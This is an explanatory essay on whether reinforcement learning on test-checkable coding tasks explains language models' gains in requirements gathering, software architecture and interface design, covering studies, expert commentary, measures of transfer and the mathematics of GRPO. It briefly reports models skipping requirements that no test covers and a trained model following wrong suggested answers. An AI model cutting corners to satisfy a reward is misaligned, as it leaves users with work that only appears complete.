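# Can reinforcement learning on checkable tasks explain progress in software architecture and design taste?

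## Hard-to-verify programming skills and how models are trained

A large language model is a program that learns from text how to continue text, and the companies that build these models now train them heavily to write software. Part of that training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which the model attempts a programming or mathematics problem, a program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A program can't easily mark much of what a good programmer does, such as finding out what a client wants, dividing the software so that other people can change it later, and judging whether a screen is clear and pleasant to use. Users report that the models are getting better at this work too. It is unclear whether training on checkable tasks causes that improvement or whether something else does, such as rewards that developers give directly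 for design.

Suppose a clinic manager asks for a system that lets patients book and cancel appointments online. Some of the work is easy to check with tests, which are short programs that run the software and compare what happens with what should happen. One test can try to book the same doctor twice at ten o'clock and confirm that the second booking fails. Another can cancel an appointment and confirm that the slot opens again. Each test takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time.

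The rest of the job is harder to test. The manager did not mention whether a patient who cancels an hour beforehand gets the deposit back, so nobody can write a test for that yet. The cancellation rule may be in one place in the code or copied in eleven, which won't matter on the day of delivery but will matter a great deal when the clinic opens a second branch. People judge by looking at the calendar whether an elderly patient will find it easy to read, and they may disagree.

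A *checkable task* is one whose result a program can mark right or wrong. A *hard-to-verify skill* is one whose results can be judged only by people, by a fallible model, or by their slow consequences. Meeting the clinic's request takes three such skills: turning requirements into software, software architecture, and interface judgement.

### Why the three skills resist checking

Turning requirements into software means working out what a client needs from a description that leaves much of it out. Fred Brooks argued in his classic essay *No Silver Bullet* that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing its concepts, and that writing them as code is minor by comparison. This skill is hard to check because the request does not contain the standard for judging the result. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of how coding tools handle realistic requests, reports that users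 leave things out either because they do not see that the information matters or because they have not decided how the software should behave. In the second case, there is not yet a correct behaviour to test for.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a coding model's success depends on information missing from the client's request. Its 100 tasks were built from software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each with at least $4,000 in total payments, and the model was given an incomplete opening request. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, passed every acceptance test on 6% of the tasks when it had no contact with the client, 49% when it could first question a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The 6% probably makes the model look worse at guessing business needs, such as a refund policy, than it is, because the missing details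 also include mundane ones, such as the command that starts the software and the format of its output, and a wrong guess about those fails the tests too. Still, the model was the same in each case, so the rise from 6% to 75% came from information alone.

Software architecture is the choice of how to divide a program into parts, which parts may depend on which, and what technologies to build on. A program with a poor architecture can pass every test and still be hard to change. Engineers use the term "architectural debt", which *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018) defines as the gap between the design a program should have and the design it has.

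Architectural flaws can remain in software for years before anyone repairs them. In *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) traced 896 architecture technical debts from introduction to removal in ten open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. When the developer who introduced a debt also repaired it, about 18% of the repairs came within thirty days, and it took roughly 1,000 days to reach 90%. Someone else repaired 81.5% of the debts. Only 6% of those repairs came within thirty days, and it took more than 3,000 days to reach 90%. These figures are only a rough guide to when a bad design starts to cause trouble, because they record when it was repaired, and they leave out debts that nobody repaired. Still, a training process that relied on this kind of evidence could wait years for feedback on one design decision.

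Interface judgement is the ability to tell a good screen from a poor one and to produce the good one. It is hard to verify because competent people disagree about the result, even though they can see it at once. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers each compare the same 600 pairs of mobile screens. On average, two designers preferred the same screen in 62.4% of the pairs, while chance would give about 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.25.

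Agreement reached 72% for forms but stayed between 54% and 57% for login flows and media players, so designers' choices would give a fairly firm verdict on the clinic's booking form and hardly any on its login page. Explaining their choices on the most contested pairs, some designers wanted a short, calm list of options, while others wanted more in one view. Some found light themes trustworthy, and others found dark ones premium. These differences seem to reflect stable tastes more than carelessness, since a model that Peng and colleagues tuned on one designer's choices predicted that designer better than a model tuned on a pooled set 20 times larger. But two strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated all the screens, so many pairs were probably close in quality. Designers might agree much more readily that a crude page is worse than a polished one.

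### Degrees of checkability

For software, a scale of verifiability is more useful than the two categories that papers on training usually use. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for instance, calls a task verifiable when it can be measured against a definitive ground truth and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity.

| Degree | Example from the clinic's system | What settles it |
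|---|---|---|
| Instant test | Two patients cannot book the same slot | A program, in under a second |
| Slow test | The system runs for three months without losing a booking | A program, after three months |
| Expert grading | The code is easy to extend to a second branch | An experienced engineer who reads it |
| No agreed standard | The login page should be dark and sparse | Nothing beyond a count of preferences |

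*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by Wei, breaks checkability into five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The rule against double booking has the first four. Architecture mainly lacks fast checks, and interface judgement lacks agreement on what is good. The word "verify" can easily mislead here, because it may cover only how the software behaves. In Wei's example, a team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. That check doesn't show whether the next team will be able to change the code.

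A task can also have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* gives the example of a chemical synthesis, which either works or does not, but finding out takes a laboratory. By contrast, a poem written to fixed constraints is easy to check even though it has no single right answer. The number of programming hours that the clinic's second branch will take is likewise a fact, but it cannot be known on the day of delivery.

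A task can also become easier to check if somebody does work in advance. Reading code for errors is tedious, as Wei notes, but tests with ample coverage make the check quick. Li and colleagues did this for requirements by writing down each client's hidden wishes and building tests from them, but they left out design-oriented jobs as too difficult to evaluate objectively. In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had three professional designers score the look of each web page from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, and used the average as the target. An average is steadier than one person's opinion, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between designers.

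*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally divides tasks into three types. A task is fully verifiable if the request alone determines the right output, ideally verifiable if the request determines it only together with some missing context, and unverifiable if subjective disagreement remains. The clinic's refund rule is ideally verifiable, because asking the manager one question settles it. The login page is unverifiable, because nobody's answer would settle it.

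### The stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text and code. Toner describes this as imitation learning because it pushes the model towards the patterns of largely human writing. Pretraining produces a *base model*. The training text includes well-organised programs, badly organised ones and many arguments about which programs are which, but pretraining rewards accurate prediction equally for all of it.

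Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate text, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of requests, each paired with a response that the developers want the model to reproduce. The model can already learn design taste at this stage from the examples they choose.

Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the goal in a form that comes to this:

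maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL

Here x is the request, y is the model's response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the whole response. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this scheme and swaps the source of the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name and placed the stage after preference training. In place of the reward model stands a *verifier*, a program that marks the attempt:

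v(x, y) = 1 if the answer matches the reference or the tests pass, and 0 otherwise

*DéjàQ* (2026) gives the same objective with the same drift penalty. Some developers drop the penalty, and Yin and colleagues set its weight, β, to zero in their experiments. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. If three of eight attempts at the booking function pass, the average reward is 0.375, so each passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failing one is 0.375 below it. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

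In a review of 2025 quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as the new major stage of training. Willison also quotes him as saying that RLVR absorbed computing power that laboratories had meant for pretraining. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) gives a similar chronology, with RLHF as the focus of 2022 and RLVR as the focus of 2025, but stresses that pretraining remains the foundation.

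### What each reward can register

A verifier's mark holds at most one bit of information, yes or no, and in the set-up of Yin and colleagues it arrives at the last token of the response. It does not identify the line that made the difference or distinguish between two programs that both pass. If all eight attempts at the booking function succeed, every mark equals the average, which gives GRPO no training signal, even if one program is tidy and another repeats the cancellation rule eleven times. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, notes that a model may also recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it, because a reward based on tests gives no credit for behaviour that no test covers. The mark is usually reliable about what it does measure, to the extent that the tests are good.

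A reward model scores responses on a continuous scale, so it can rank two programs that both pass their tests. Anything that swayed the people who made the comparisons can influence the score, including clarity, layout, tone and apparent correctness. But the score only predicts preferences. The reward model in Yin and colleagues' experiments is not given a reference answer, and where raters disagree as much as the designers in *DesignPref* did, the score reflects that disagreement.

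Some graders fall between the two. For questions whose answers can be worded in many ways, Yin and colleagues use a small language model as the verifier. It compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it finds no answer. A *model judge* is less constrained. It is a language model that developers use to grade or compare outputs, with or without a reference, and sometimes against a written list of criteria (a rubric reward). Toner says such a judge can evaluate just about anything, but there is no guarantee that its evaluation tracks what anyone cares about.

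Released models are often trained with several of these training methods at once. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on one such model, its developers used rule-based checkers for code and logic, and model verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks with no verifiable answer, they used a reward model that estimates the chance that a response is better than a fixed reference response. An improvement in the interfaces such a model designs could therefore have come from the rewards on checkable tasks, from the reward model's scores, or from pretraining.

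### Tasks a model can practise

In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy judges where reinforcement learning can work by asking to what extent an AI can "practice" the task. The environment must be *resettable*, so that a new attempt can start; *efficient*, so that many attempts are possible; and *rewardable*, so that an automated process can reward any attempt.

*UI-Mate* (2026), for example, trains models to operate graphical interfaces. Every task comes with a fixed starting state, a finished state that is known to be reachable, and a program that must return 0 on the first and 1 on the second. This guarantees only that the program agrees with the reference solution, so the developers separately check whether it tests for what the instruction requires.

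The rule against double booking meets all of Karpathy's conditions because developers can restore an empty database, let the model try a thousand times, and test each attempt. The three hard-to-verify skills each fail a different condition. A real clinic manager can't be reset, since nobody can ask her the same question a thousand times and get a fresh answer, so Li and colleagues simulate the client. Architecture is easy to reset by copying the code, but a full attempt includes the year of changes that follows, which makes repeated attempts too inefficient. A model can easily generate and regenerate interfaces, but they lack an automated reward that does not depend on a model of somebody's taste.

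Developers can try to repair each of these failures with simulated clients, compressed histories of changes or learned judges. Toner described an alternative in which these repairs are unnecessary because gains on automatically graded work carry over to work that isn't graded that way. She thought some of this spillover was already visible, but did not claim to know how far it would go.

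## Competing explanations and the evidence that would separate them

Toner expects two questions to shape the next stretch of AI progress: how far such spillover goes, and where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can grade answers to hard problems automatically. If a new model designs a clearer calendar page for the clinic than last year's model did, the improvement may have come from practice on web pages that an automatic grader scored, or it may have spilled over from practice on problems like the double-booking test. The manager cannot tell which from the page alone.

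People outside a company often can't tell which happened. Toner gives the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. OpenAI said it trained the tool by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks made for the purpose. That could mean OpenAI had found a way to grade browsing automatically on a large scale, or that training on mathematics and code had improved the underlying model's ability to learn so much that a little training on browsing was enough.

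Toner's own guess combines the two. She expects developers to find ways to grade a few more domains automatically. She also expects that training to generalise well enough that many other domains will need only small, hand-picked datasets, though "small" could still mean thousands of examples per domain. If she is right, the improvement would require both checkable tasks and design examples.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

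Dario Amodei, CEO of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the company already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He was explaining why he had only a little doubt about AI doing work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Patel objected that emphasising verification so much suggests a lack of belief in generalisation, since people become good at both verifiable and unverifiable work. Amodei replied that generalisation was why he was almost sure. He said he could be wrong if models mastered everything verifiable and much of that carried over, but some unverifiable work stayed out of reach. Patel then doubted that such models could automate even software engineering, because engineers also write long memos about their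 vision. Amodei thought those memos were the company's job but agreed that engineers write design documents.

Amodei argues by analogy with pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel had argued that building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, as a whole industry does, would be pointless if the models were about to learn on the job as people do. Amodei replied in the interview that the environments are meant to provide variety and don't need to cover every skill.

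Amodei can see unpublished Anthropic results, which gives his claim some weight. But he gave no measurement, he did not mention architecture or interfaces, and his company sells the models. He also listed subjective rewards such as RLHF alongside objective ones when he described what makes reinforcement learning scale, so the gains he sees may not come from checkable tasks alone. As training covers more tasks, fewer untrained tasks remain on which to observe transfer.

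Some habits could plausibly carry over. Toner mentions the habits of going back after noticing a mistake and of breaking a problem into pieces. A model with those habits might notice that it has copied the clinic's cancellation rule into a third file, and then move the rule to one place. It is harder to see how the model would learn from either habit that elderly patients struggle with thin grey text.

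That knowledge would have to come from human writing. In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Jacob Pfau argues that human data currently connects verifiable work to fuzzier judgement. For example, people write up their proofs for others and know what good code structure looks like. He worries that this connection will weaken as models surpass human abilities, and that preference data, which he considers much less reliable, will increasingly fill the gap. If he is right, transfer depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

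### Rewards aimed at design

The opposite view starts from what Wei calls the verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Karpathy, in the post that Willison reproduced, similarly calls verifiability the most predictive feature. Taken strictly, this means design skills should lag until somebody makes them gradable. If they have improved, somebody probably built a grader, such as a reward model trained on designers' choices or a model judge with a rubric.

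There is at least a market for such graders. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, a page by the investment firm Wing VC, describes companies that pay experts to write rubrics with items concrete enough for a program to check, and another company that explicitly aims at design and taste. So people are trying to reward design directly, but the page doesn't show that the rewards work.

Gavin Leech's review, *AI in 2025* (2025), also fits this view. Leech thought that models had improved on what developers explicitly optimised, such as coding and vision, but not hugely on everything else. He concluded that the progress was consistent with training that covers more and more kinds of task without generalising very far. His review does not cover models released after the end of 2025.

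The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to Amodei's interview, suggested that more work is verifiable than people think if one counts the necessary parts of a task and the ways they combine. On the clinic's calendar page, a program can measure the contrast between text and background and confirm that every button fits on a phone. In the code, it can count how many files someone must edit to change the cancellation rule. A developer who rewards good results on these measurements is using checkable tasks, but is also rewarding design directly. It seems most useful to classify a reward by the skill it targets, so a contrast check counts as a direct reward for design. A page can pass every such check and still confuse people, so Mowshowitz's suggestion depends largely on whether anyone can also check how the parts combine.

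Direct reward might also explain progress in one skill while transfer explains it in another, because hard-to-verify tasks are hard to verify for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A developer with enough money could test an architecture by simulating a year of changes, but more money would not make designers agree about a login page.

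### Pretraining, elicitation and tools

Newer models may also have better taste because their developers pretrained them on more or better text. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* argues that pretraining sets a ceiling that models struggle to exceed. It also argues that research taste depends on how much control the learner has over its own exploration before it receives feedback, and rejects the usual explanation that taste lags because verifiable rewards are missing.

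*AI in 2025* gives some support to the pretraining explanation. It reports that GPT-4.5, a very large pretraining run that OpenAI did not turn into a reasoning model, was still among the top five on LMArena at the end of 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. LMArena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, so a model can evidently produce answers people like without heavy RLVR. But preferring a model's answers is very different from judging its software architecture.

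Better pretraining could also make direct rewards more effective. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable partly because of the limits of current models. A stronger model might judge interfaces more reliably, and developers could then use its scores as a reward.

Elicitation is the possibility that training only makes a model use abilities it already had. *AI in 2025* calls this the deflationary theory of RLVR. Researchers usually test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@128, the model now succeeds more often on its first attempt at problems it could already solve by trying repeatedly.

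The evidence from checkable tasks is mixed. *The RL Training Recipe*, the Machine Learning at Scale newsletter's summary of a training study, reports that reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of task raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On unfamiliar tasks, it raised pass@128 only when the training problems were ones the model failed at first but could solve within several attempts.

Elicitation and transfer can both be true. If training a model to pass tests makes it use its existing knowledge of tidy code more often, then training on a rewarded skill has improved an unrewarded one, which is transfer. But improvement that comes only from elicitation can't exceed the taste the base model already has. That limit may be high, because the base model was trained on a lot of discussion of good and bad programs.

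A coding product can improve while the model inside it stays the same. If the product lets the model open the clinic's calendar page, look at a screenshot and try again, the model can catch overlapping text it would otherwise miss. *AI in 2025* mentions similar tricks, such as having a model think before it next uses a tool, and claims that systems in which models generate and then verify work are much more powerful than single models. People who compare this year's coding assistant with last year's are usually comparing different tools as well as different models.

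### Faulty measurement

Some of the progress may not be real. *AI in 2025* describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of four things: real general capability, test material that leaked into training, fitting to a small set of fixed test examples, and heavy reinforcement learning on a narrow set of useful tasks. Leech thought a quarter each was a reasonable guess, but had low confidence in it and did not estimate it from data. The last of the four is a real improvement for anyone who needs those tasks. For example, a clinic still gets a better booking page from a model trained narrowly on booking pages.

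Design evaluation has another source of error, because a reviewer may credit a model with better taste when only the checkable part of its work improved, such as whether a page's buttons work. Model judges can make the same mistake, and they may also prefer longer or more elaborate work.

### Putting a number on spillover

Leech's post said it was still unclear, after two years of trying, whether training on tasks with a verifier helps on tasks without one. One reader strongly disagreed. To make the disagreement testable, Leech, who comments as technicalities, proposed dividing the normalised improvement on non-verifiable tasks by the normalised improvement on verifiable ones. He guessed that this ratio was under 10%. He also pointed out that nobody outside the AI companies knows which environments they train on, so outsiders can't be certain which tasks are untrained.

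Pfau answered in different units, guessing that for closely related tasks a model would most likely need 3 to 10 times as many samples to reach a given level by transfer as by direct training. His example was practicing olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. He added that the multiplier is not really constant because of diminishing returns.

The *transfer ratio* is a third measure. It compares the gain on a skill from training elsewhere with the gain from rewarding that skill directly on an equal budget. For design it is:

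transfer ratio = (D_tests − D_neither) ÷ (D_design − D_neither)

D is the quality of a model's designs, and the label shows which reward the model received. A ratio of 1 means that training on tests improves design as much as a direct reward does, and a ratio of 0 means that it does not improve design.

These measures can make the same result look very different. Suppose training on tests raises a model's pass rate from 40 to 80 and its design rating from 40 to 42, both out of 100. With both scales normalised in the same way, the spillover by Leech's measure is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. Suppose also that a direct design reward on the same budget would have raised the rating only to 44. The transfer ratio is then 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The figures differ because Leech's measure compares the design gain with the gain in code, while the transfer ratio compares it with the gain from a direct design reward.

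Pfau's guess also implies different transfer ratios depending on how gains grow with the number of samples. If gains are proportional to samples, a multiplier of 3 to 10 means a ratio of 0.33 to 0.1. But gains usually slow down as samples increase. Suppose they begin after 100 samples and each further tenfold increase adds 10 points. Direct training on 100,000 samples then adds 30 points. Transfer adds 20 points with a multiplier of 10, for a ratio of 0.67, and about 25 points with a multiplier of 3, for a ratio of 0.84. So Leech and Pfau could both be right about the same model.

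*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compares indirect training with direct training. It reports that models trained on easy examples often did relatively well on hard ones, and sometimes did as well as models trained on hard examples, which would be a transfer ratio close to 1. But going from easy to hard questions is probably a much shorter step than going from passing tests to judging a calendar page.

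The ratio can also be negative. *AI in 2025* reports that 11% of the abilities measured by ADeLe, a set of tests that estimates abilities separately, were lower in OpenAI's o3 than in its predecessor. Refusals to answer may have counted as lost abilities, so the true figure could be smaller. Still, training that improves some skills may damage others.

### What each explanation predicts

| Main cause | What should happen | What would count against it |
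|---|---|---|
| Transfer from checkable tasks | Design improves as training on tests increases, with no reward for design | Training on tests leaves design unchanged |
| Direct reward for design | Gains are largest on the kinds of design that developers rewarded | Gains are just as large where no developer rewarded design |
| Better pretraining | Newer base models already produce better designs | Design improves between two models built on the same base model |
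| Elicitation | The starting model's best designs out of many match the trained model's usual ones | The trained model regularly produces designs better than any the starting model produces |
| Tools and instructions | An old model improves when it gets the new tools | The gap between old and new models is the same with identical tools |
| Faulty measurement | The gain shrinks on unpublished projects with blind expert judges | The gain survives both precautions |

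Some of these observations are fairly easy to make. For example, anyone with access to an old model can run it with new tools. Transfer and direct reward are the hardest causes to separate in released models, because developers disclose only part of what they reward. Rewards for design can also generalise to other design tasks. If rewarding a model for its marketing pages also improves its booking forms, an outsider who knows only that developers did not reward booking forms could mistake the improvement for transfer from tests.

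### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could settle much of this by making four copies of one model after pretraining and light fine-tuning. The researcher would train one copy with rewards only for passing tests, one with rewards only for design, one with both, and one with neither. Every copy would get the same amount of computing power, and the copy with no rewards would use it for more training on ordinary text. Because the copies share a base model and use the same tools, neither pretraining nor tools could explain a difference between them.

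All four copies then build software for projects that are new to them. Experts compare two versions of each project by using the interfaces and reading the code, without knowing which copy made which version. To judge architecture, they should also try to make a change, such as adding the clinic's second branch, because this comes closer to testing the consequences that matter, which take time to appear. Yin and colleagues' experiment, which varies prompts and rewards separately, is a smaller test of the same kind.

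The copy trained on tests will probably produce more software that works, and experts will prefer it for that reason, so the researcher should also report results for pairs in which both versions pass the same hidden tests, although these will tend to be the easier projects. The experts must not be the people whose preferences trained the design reward, or the design copy could win by learning their personal tastes. If the design reward barely improves design, the denominator of the transfer ratio will be close to zero, and even a tiny amount of transfer will look large.

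The copy trained on both rewards provides a test of Toner's guess. Because its budget is split between the two rewards, the researcher should compare it with copies trained on tests alone or design alone for half the budget. If it improves more than those two copies combined, the rewards work better together than separately. The order of training may also matter. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that RLVR can improve the current objective while making the behaviour needed for a later objective too rare to reinforce. A copy trained on tests first might therefore stop producing the unusual layouts that a design reward would have encouraged. Mixing the two rewards from the start would reduce that risk.

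The researcher could also measure how design quality changes with the amount of training, by saving the tests-only copy after a quarter, half and all of its training and having the experts judge each version. If transfer is strong, design should keep improving as training continues. If training mostly elicits existing taste, design should improve early and then level off at about the quality of the starting model's best attempts. An early jump could also mean that the model has learned to finish its work, so the researcher would also need to count how many projects each version completes.

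### How many comparisons it would take

Suppose experts prefer the tests-only copy's work to the no-reward copy's work 55% of the time. To tell that apart from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the researcher needs:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 190 comparisons, while detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900.

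Disagreement between experts pulls every win rate towards 50%, so even a win rate of 55% can be meaningful. The designers in *DesignPref* agreed about as often as they would if each pair of designs split them 75 to 25. At that level of disagreement, a copy whose page is the majority's choice in 60% of projects would win only about 55% of individual comparisons. A study with 100 comparisons would probably fail to distinguish that from 50%.

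The 780 comparisons must also be independent, which in the simplest case means 780 projects with one expert each. Having several experts judge each project reduces the number of projects needed, but not proportionally, because verdicts on the same pair tend to agree. If ten experts judge each pair and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.25, those ten verdicts carry about as much information as three independent ones. The study would then need roughly 2,540 verdicts on 254 projects.

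Even then, the result would apply only to two particular models. Another training run with the same rewards could turn out differently by chance, so the researcher should repeat each run several times. Measuring the transfer ratio is harder still. If the tests-only copy wins 55% of 780 comparisons against the no-reward copy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51.5% to 58.5%. Suppose the design-only copy wins exactly 70% against the same opponent. The transfer ratio, which is the tests-only copy's margin above 50% divided by the design-only copy's margin, could then be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.42. The study would show that some transfer exists, but not whether it is a tenth or a third of what direct training achieves.

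### What public checkpoints could show

Training four copies of a large model several times is expensive. A cheaper option is to use the checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that some developers publish after each stage of training. Experts could compare designs from the checkpoints just before and just after the RLVR stage. Only that stage separates them, so any difference would come from it or from chance. Comparing a base model with the finished product is much less informative, because fine-tuning and preference training also come between them.

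*Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) studies how far such gains carry over, both by comparing a wide range of public models with their base models and by training models on one domain at a time. With both methods, gains carried over inconsistently and could vanish in domains that need different patterns of reasoning. This agreement gives some reason to trust checkpoint comparisons when the full experiment is impractical.

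Checkpoints have limits that more judges cannot fix. Those from *Tulu 3*, for instance, could show only what RLVR adds to a model already trained on people's preferences. The checkable tasks may also be the wrong ones. As Toner notes, the tasks for *Tulu 3* included instructions to write an answer of a certain length or use certain keywords, and practice at these is a poor test of whether writing code that passes tests improves architecture. Nobody can calculate a transfer ratio unless the developer also publishes a version rewarded only for design on the same budget.

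## Theory: how a pass-or-fail reward could change design habits

Rewarding a model for passing tests could make its code tidier, even though the tests do not measure tidiness. This could happen because the training algorithm reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including choices that had nothing to do with the success.

### From marks to changes in the model

GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), whose experiments used 64 attempts per task. It turns each attempt's mark into an *advantage*:

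advantage = (mark − group's average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the group's marks

In the earlier example, where three of eight attempts at the booking function pass, the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second large model to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead.

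Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in the same context and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. In addition to any drift penalty, the algorithm limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. The updated model then makes new attempts for the next round.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that repeating this process with pass-or-fail marks gives the model a higher chance of success than the reference copy had. The proof covers only passing, but rewarding a passing attempt also reinforces its variable names, its comments and the choice to keep the cancellation rule in one file. In any one round, much of this is luck. Over many rounds the luck tends to average out, and the model comes to favor choices that appear more often in passing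 attempts than in failing ones.

### Why an unrewarded trait needs a correlation with passing

Suppose the model writes two kinds of program for a task, well-structured and tangled. Let s be the share that is structured, and let p₁ and p₂ be the pass rates of structured and tangled programs. The average mark is m = s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₂. Subtracting it from each pass rate shows how far each kind of program is from the average:

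structured: p₁ − m = (1 − s)(p₁ − p₂)

tangled: p₂ − m = −s(p₁ − p₂)

Now suppose that a single adjustable number, the log-odds of writing a structured program, controls s. A structured attempt moves this number by its advantage times (1 − s), and a tangled attempt moves it by its advantage times −s. Averaged over all attempts, this gives:

push towards structure = s(1 − s)(p₁ − p₂) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the marks. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same form for a model that produces good or bad solutions. The top of the fraction is the covariance between being structured and passing, so the formula can also be written as:

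push towards structure = correlation with passing × √(s(1 − s))

If structure has no correlation with passing, training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the correlation is negative, training discourages it. Training also has no effect on structure if the model always or never writes structured programs, because the algorithm then can't compare structured programs with unstructured ones. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives a similar rule for any number of kinds of behaviour, in which each kind's weight changes by its share times the gap between its reward and the average reward.

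GRPO reinforces a design habit only if the habit correlates with passing among attempts at the same task. If the model writes tidy code on easy tasks and tangled code on hard ones, tidy programs will pass more often overall. But GRPO compares each attempt only with others at its own task, so this pattern does not reinforce tidiness.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general result, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a trait can be scored from the output alone, an update changes the trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. The equation is exact, but it describes what training reinforced, which may not match the reward perfectly.

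They also tested how a trait's link with reward affects its spread, using a small artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score. A trait that was not itself rewarded became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, but it could not spread if none of the answers had it.

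Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. They put a suggested answer in each prompt and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were correct, following them helped the model pass, and it ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. A design habit could likewise become more common because it helps with the training tasks, and then do harm elsewhere.

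The size of such effects is harder to predict than their direction. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a related covariance rule for how varied a model's outputs are with real training runs and found only weak agreement. The paper suggests the rule fails because it assumes a simpler method of updating the model than developers use.

### A worked example

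Suppose a quarter of the model's attempts at the booking system are well structured. The table applies the formula to three made-up rewards. The last column gives the share of passing programs that are well structured.

| What earns the reward | Structured programs succeed | Tangled programs succeed | Correlation | Structured share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a single test | 60% | 60% | 0 | 25% |
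| Surviving five successive changes | 59% | 33% | +0.23 | 37.5% |
| Passing a single test, when structure costs effort | 58% | 60% | −0.02 | 24.4% |

With a single test that both kinds pass 60% of the time, structure gets no push, however much an engineer would value it.

In the second case, somebody changes the program five times, perhaps to add a branch and then a new kind of appointment, and the model earns the reward only if the tests pass after every change. If a structured program passes after each change with probability 0.9 and a tangled one with probability 0.8, they pass after all five with probabilities 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The gap grows from 0.1 for one change to about 0.26 for five, and training favours structure even though the reward doesn't measure it directly.

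In the third case, the model uses part of a limited budget to organise the code and has less left for making it correct. Training then discourages structure, though the effect is only about a thirteenth as strong as in the second case.

If the reward also requires programs to survive a few later changes, structured programs can earn it more often despite their lower pass rate on the first test. For example, if 58% of structured programs and 60% of unstructured ones pass the first test, and their chances of then surviving one change are 90% and 80%, about 52% of structured programs earn the reward, compared with 48% of unstructured ones. If the chances of surviving each change are instead 81% and 80%, it takes three changes before structured programs earn the reward more often.

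These results assume that the changes succeed or fail independently, at constant rates. In practice, the gap may widen, since studies find that code often deteriorates as models extend it. It may also narrow as a model gets better at working with tangled code.

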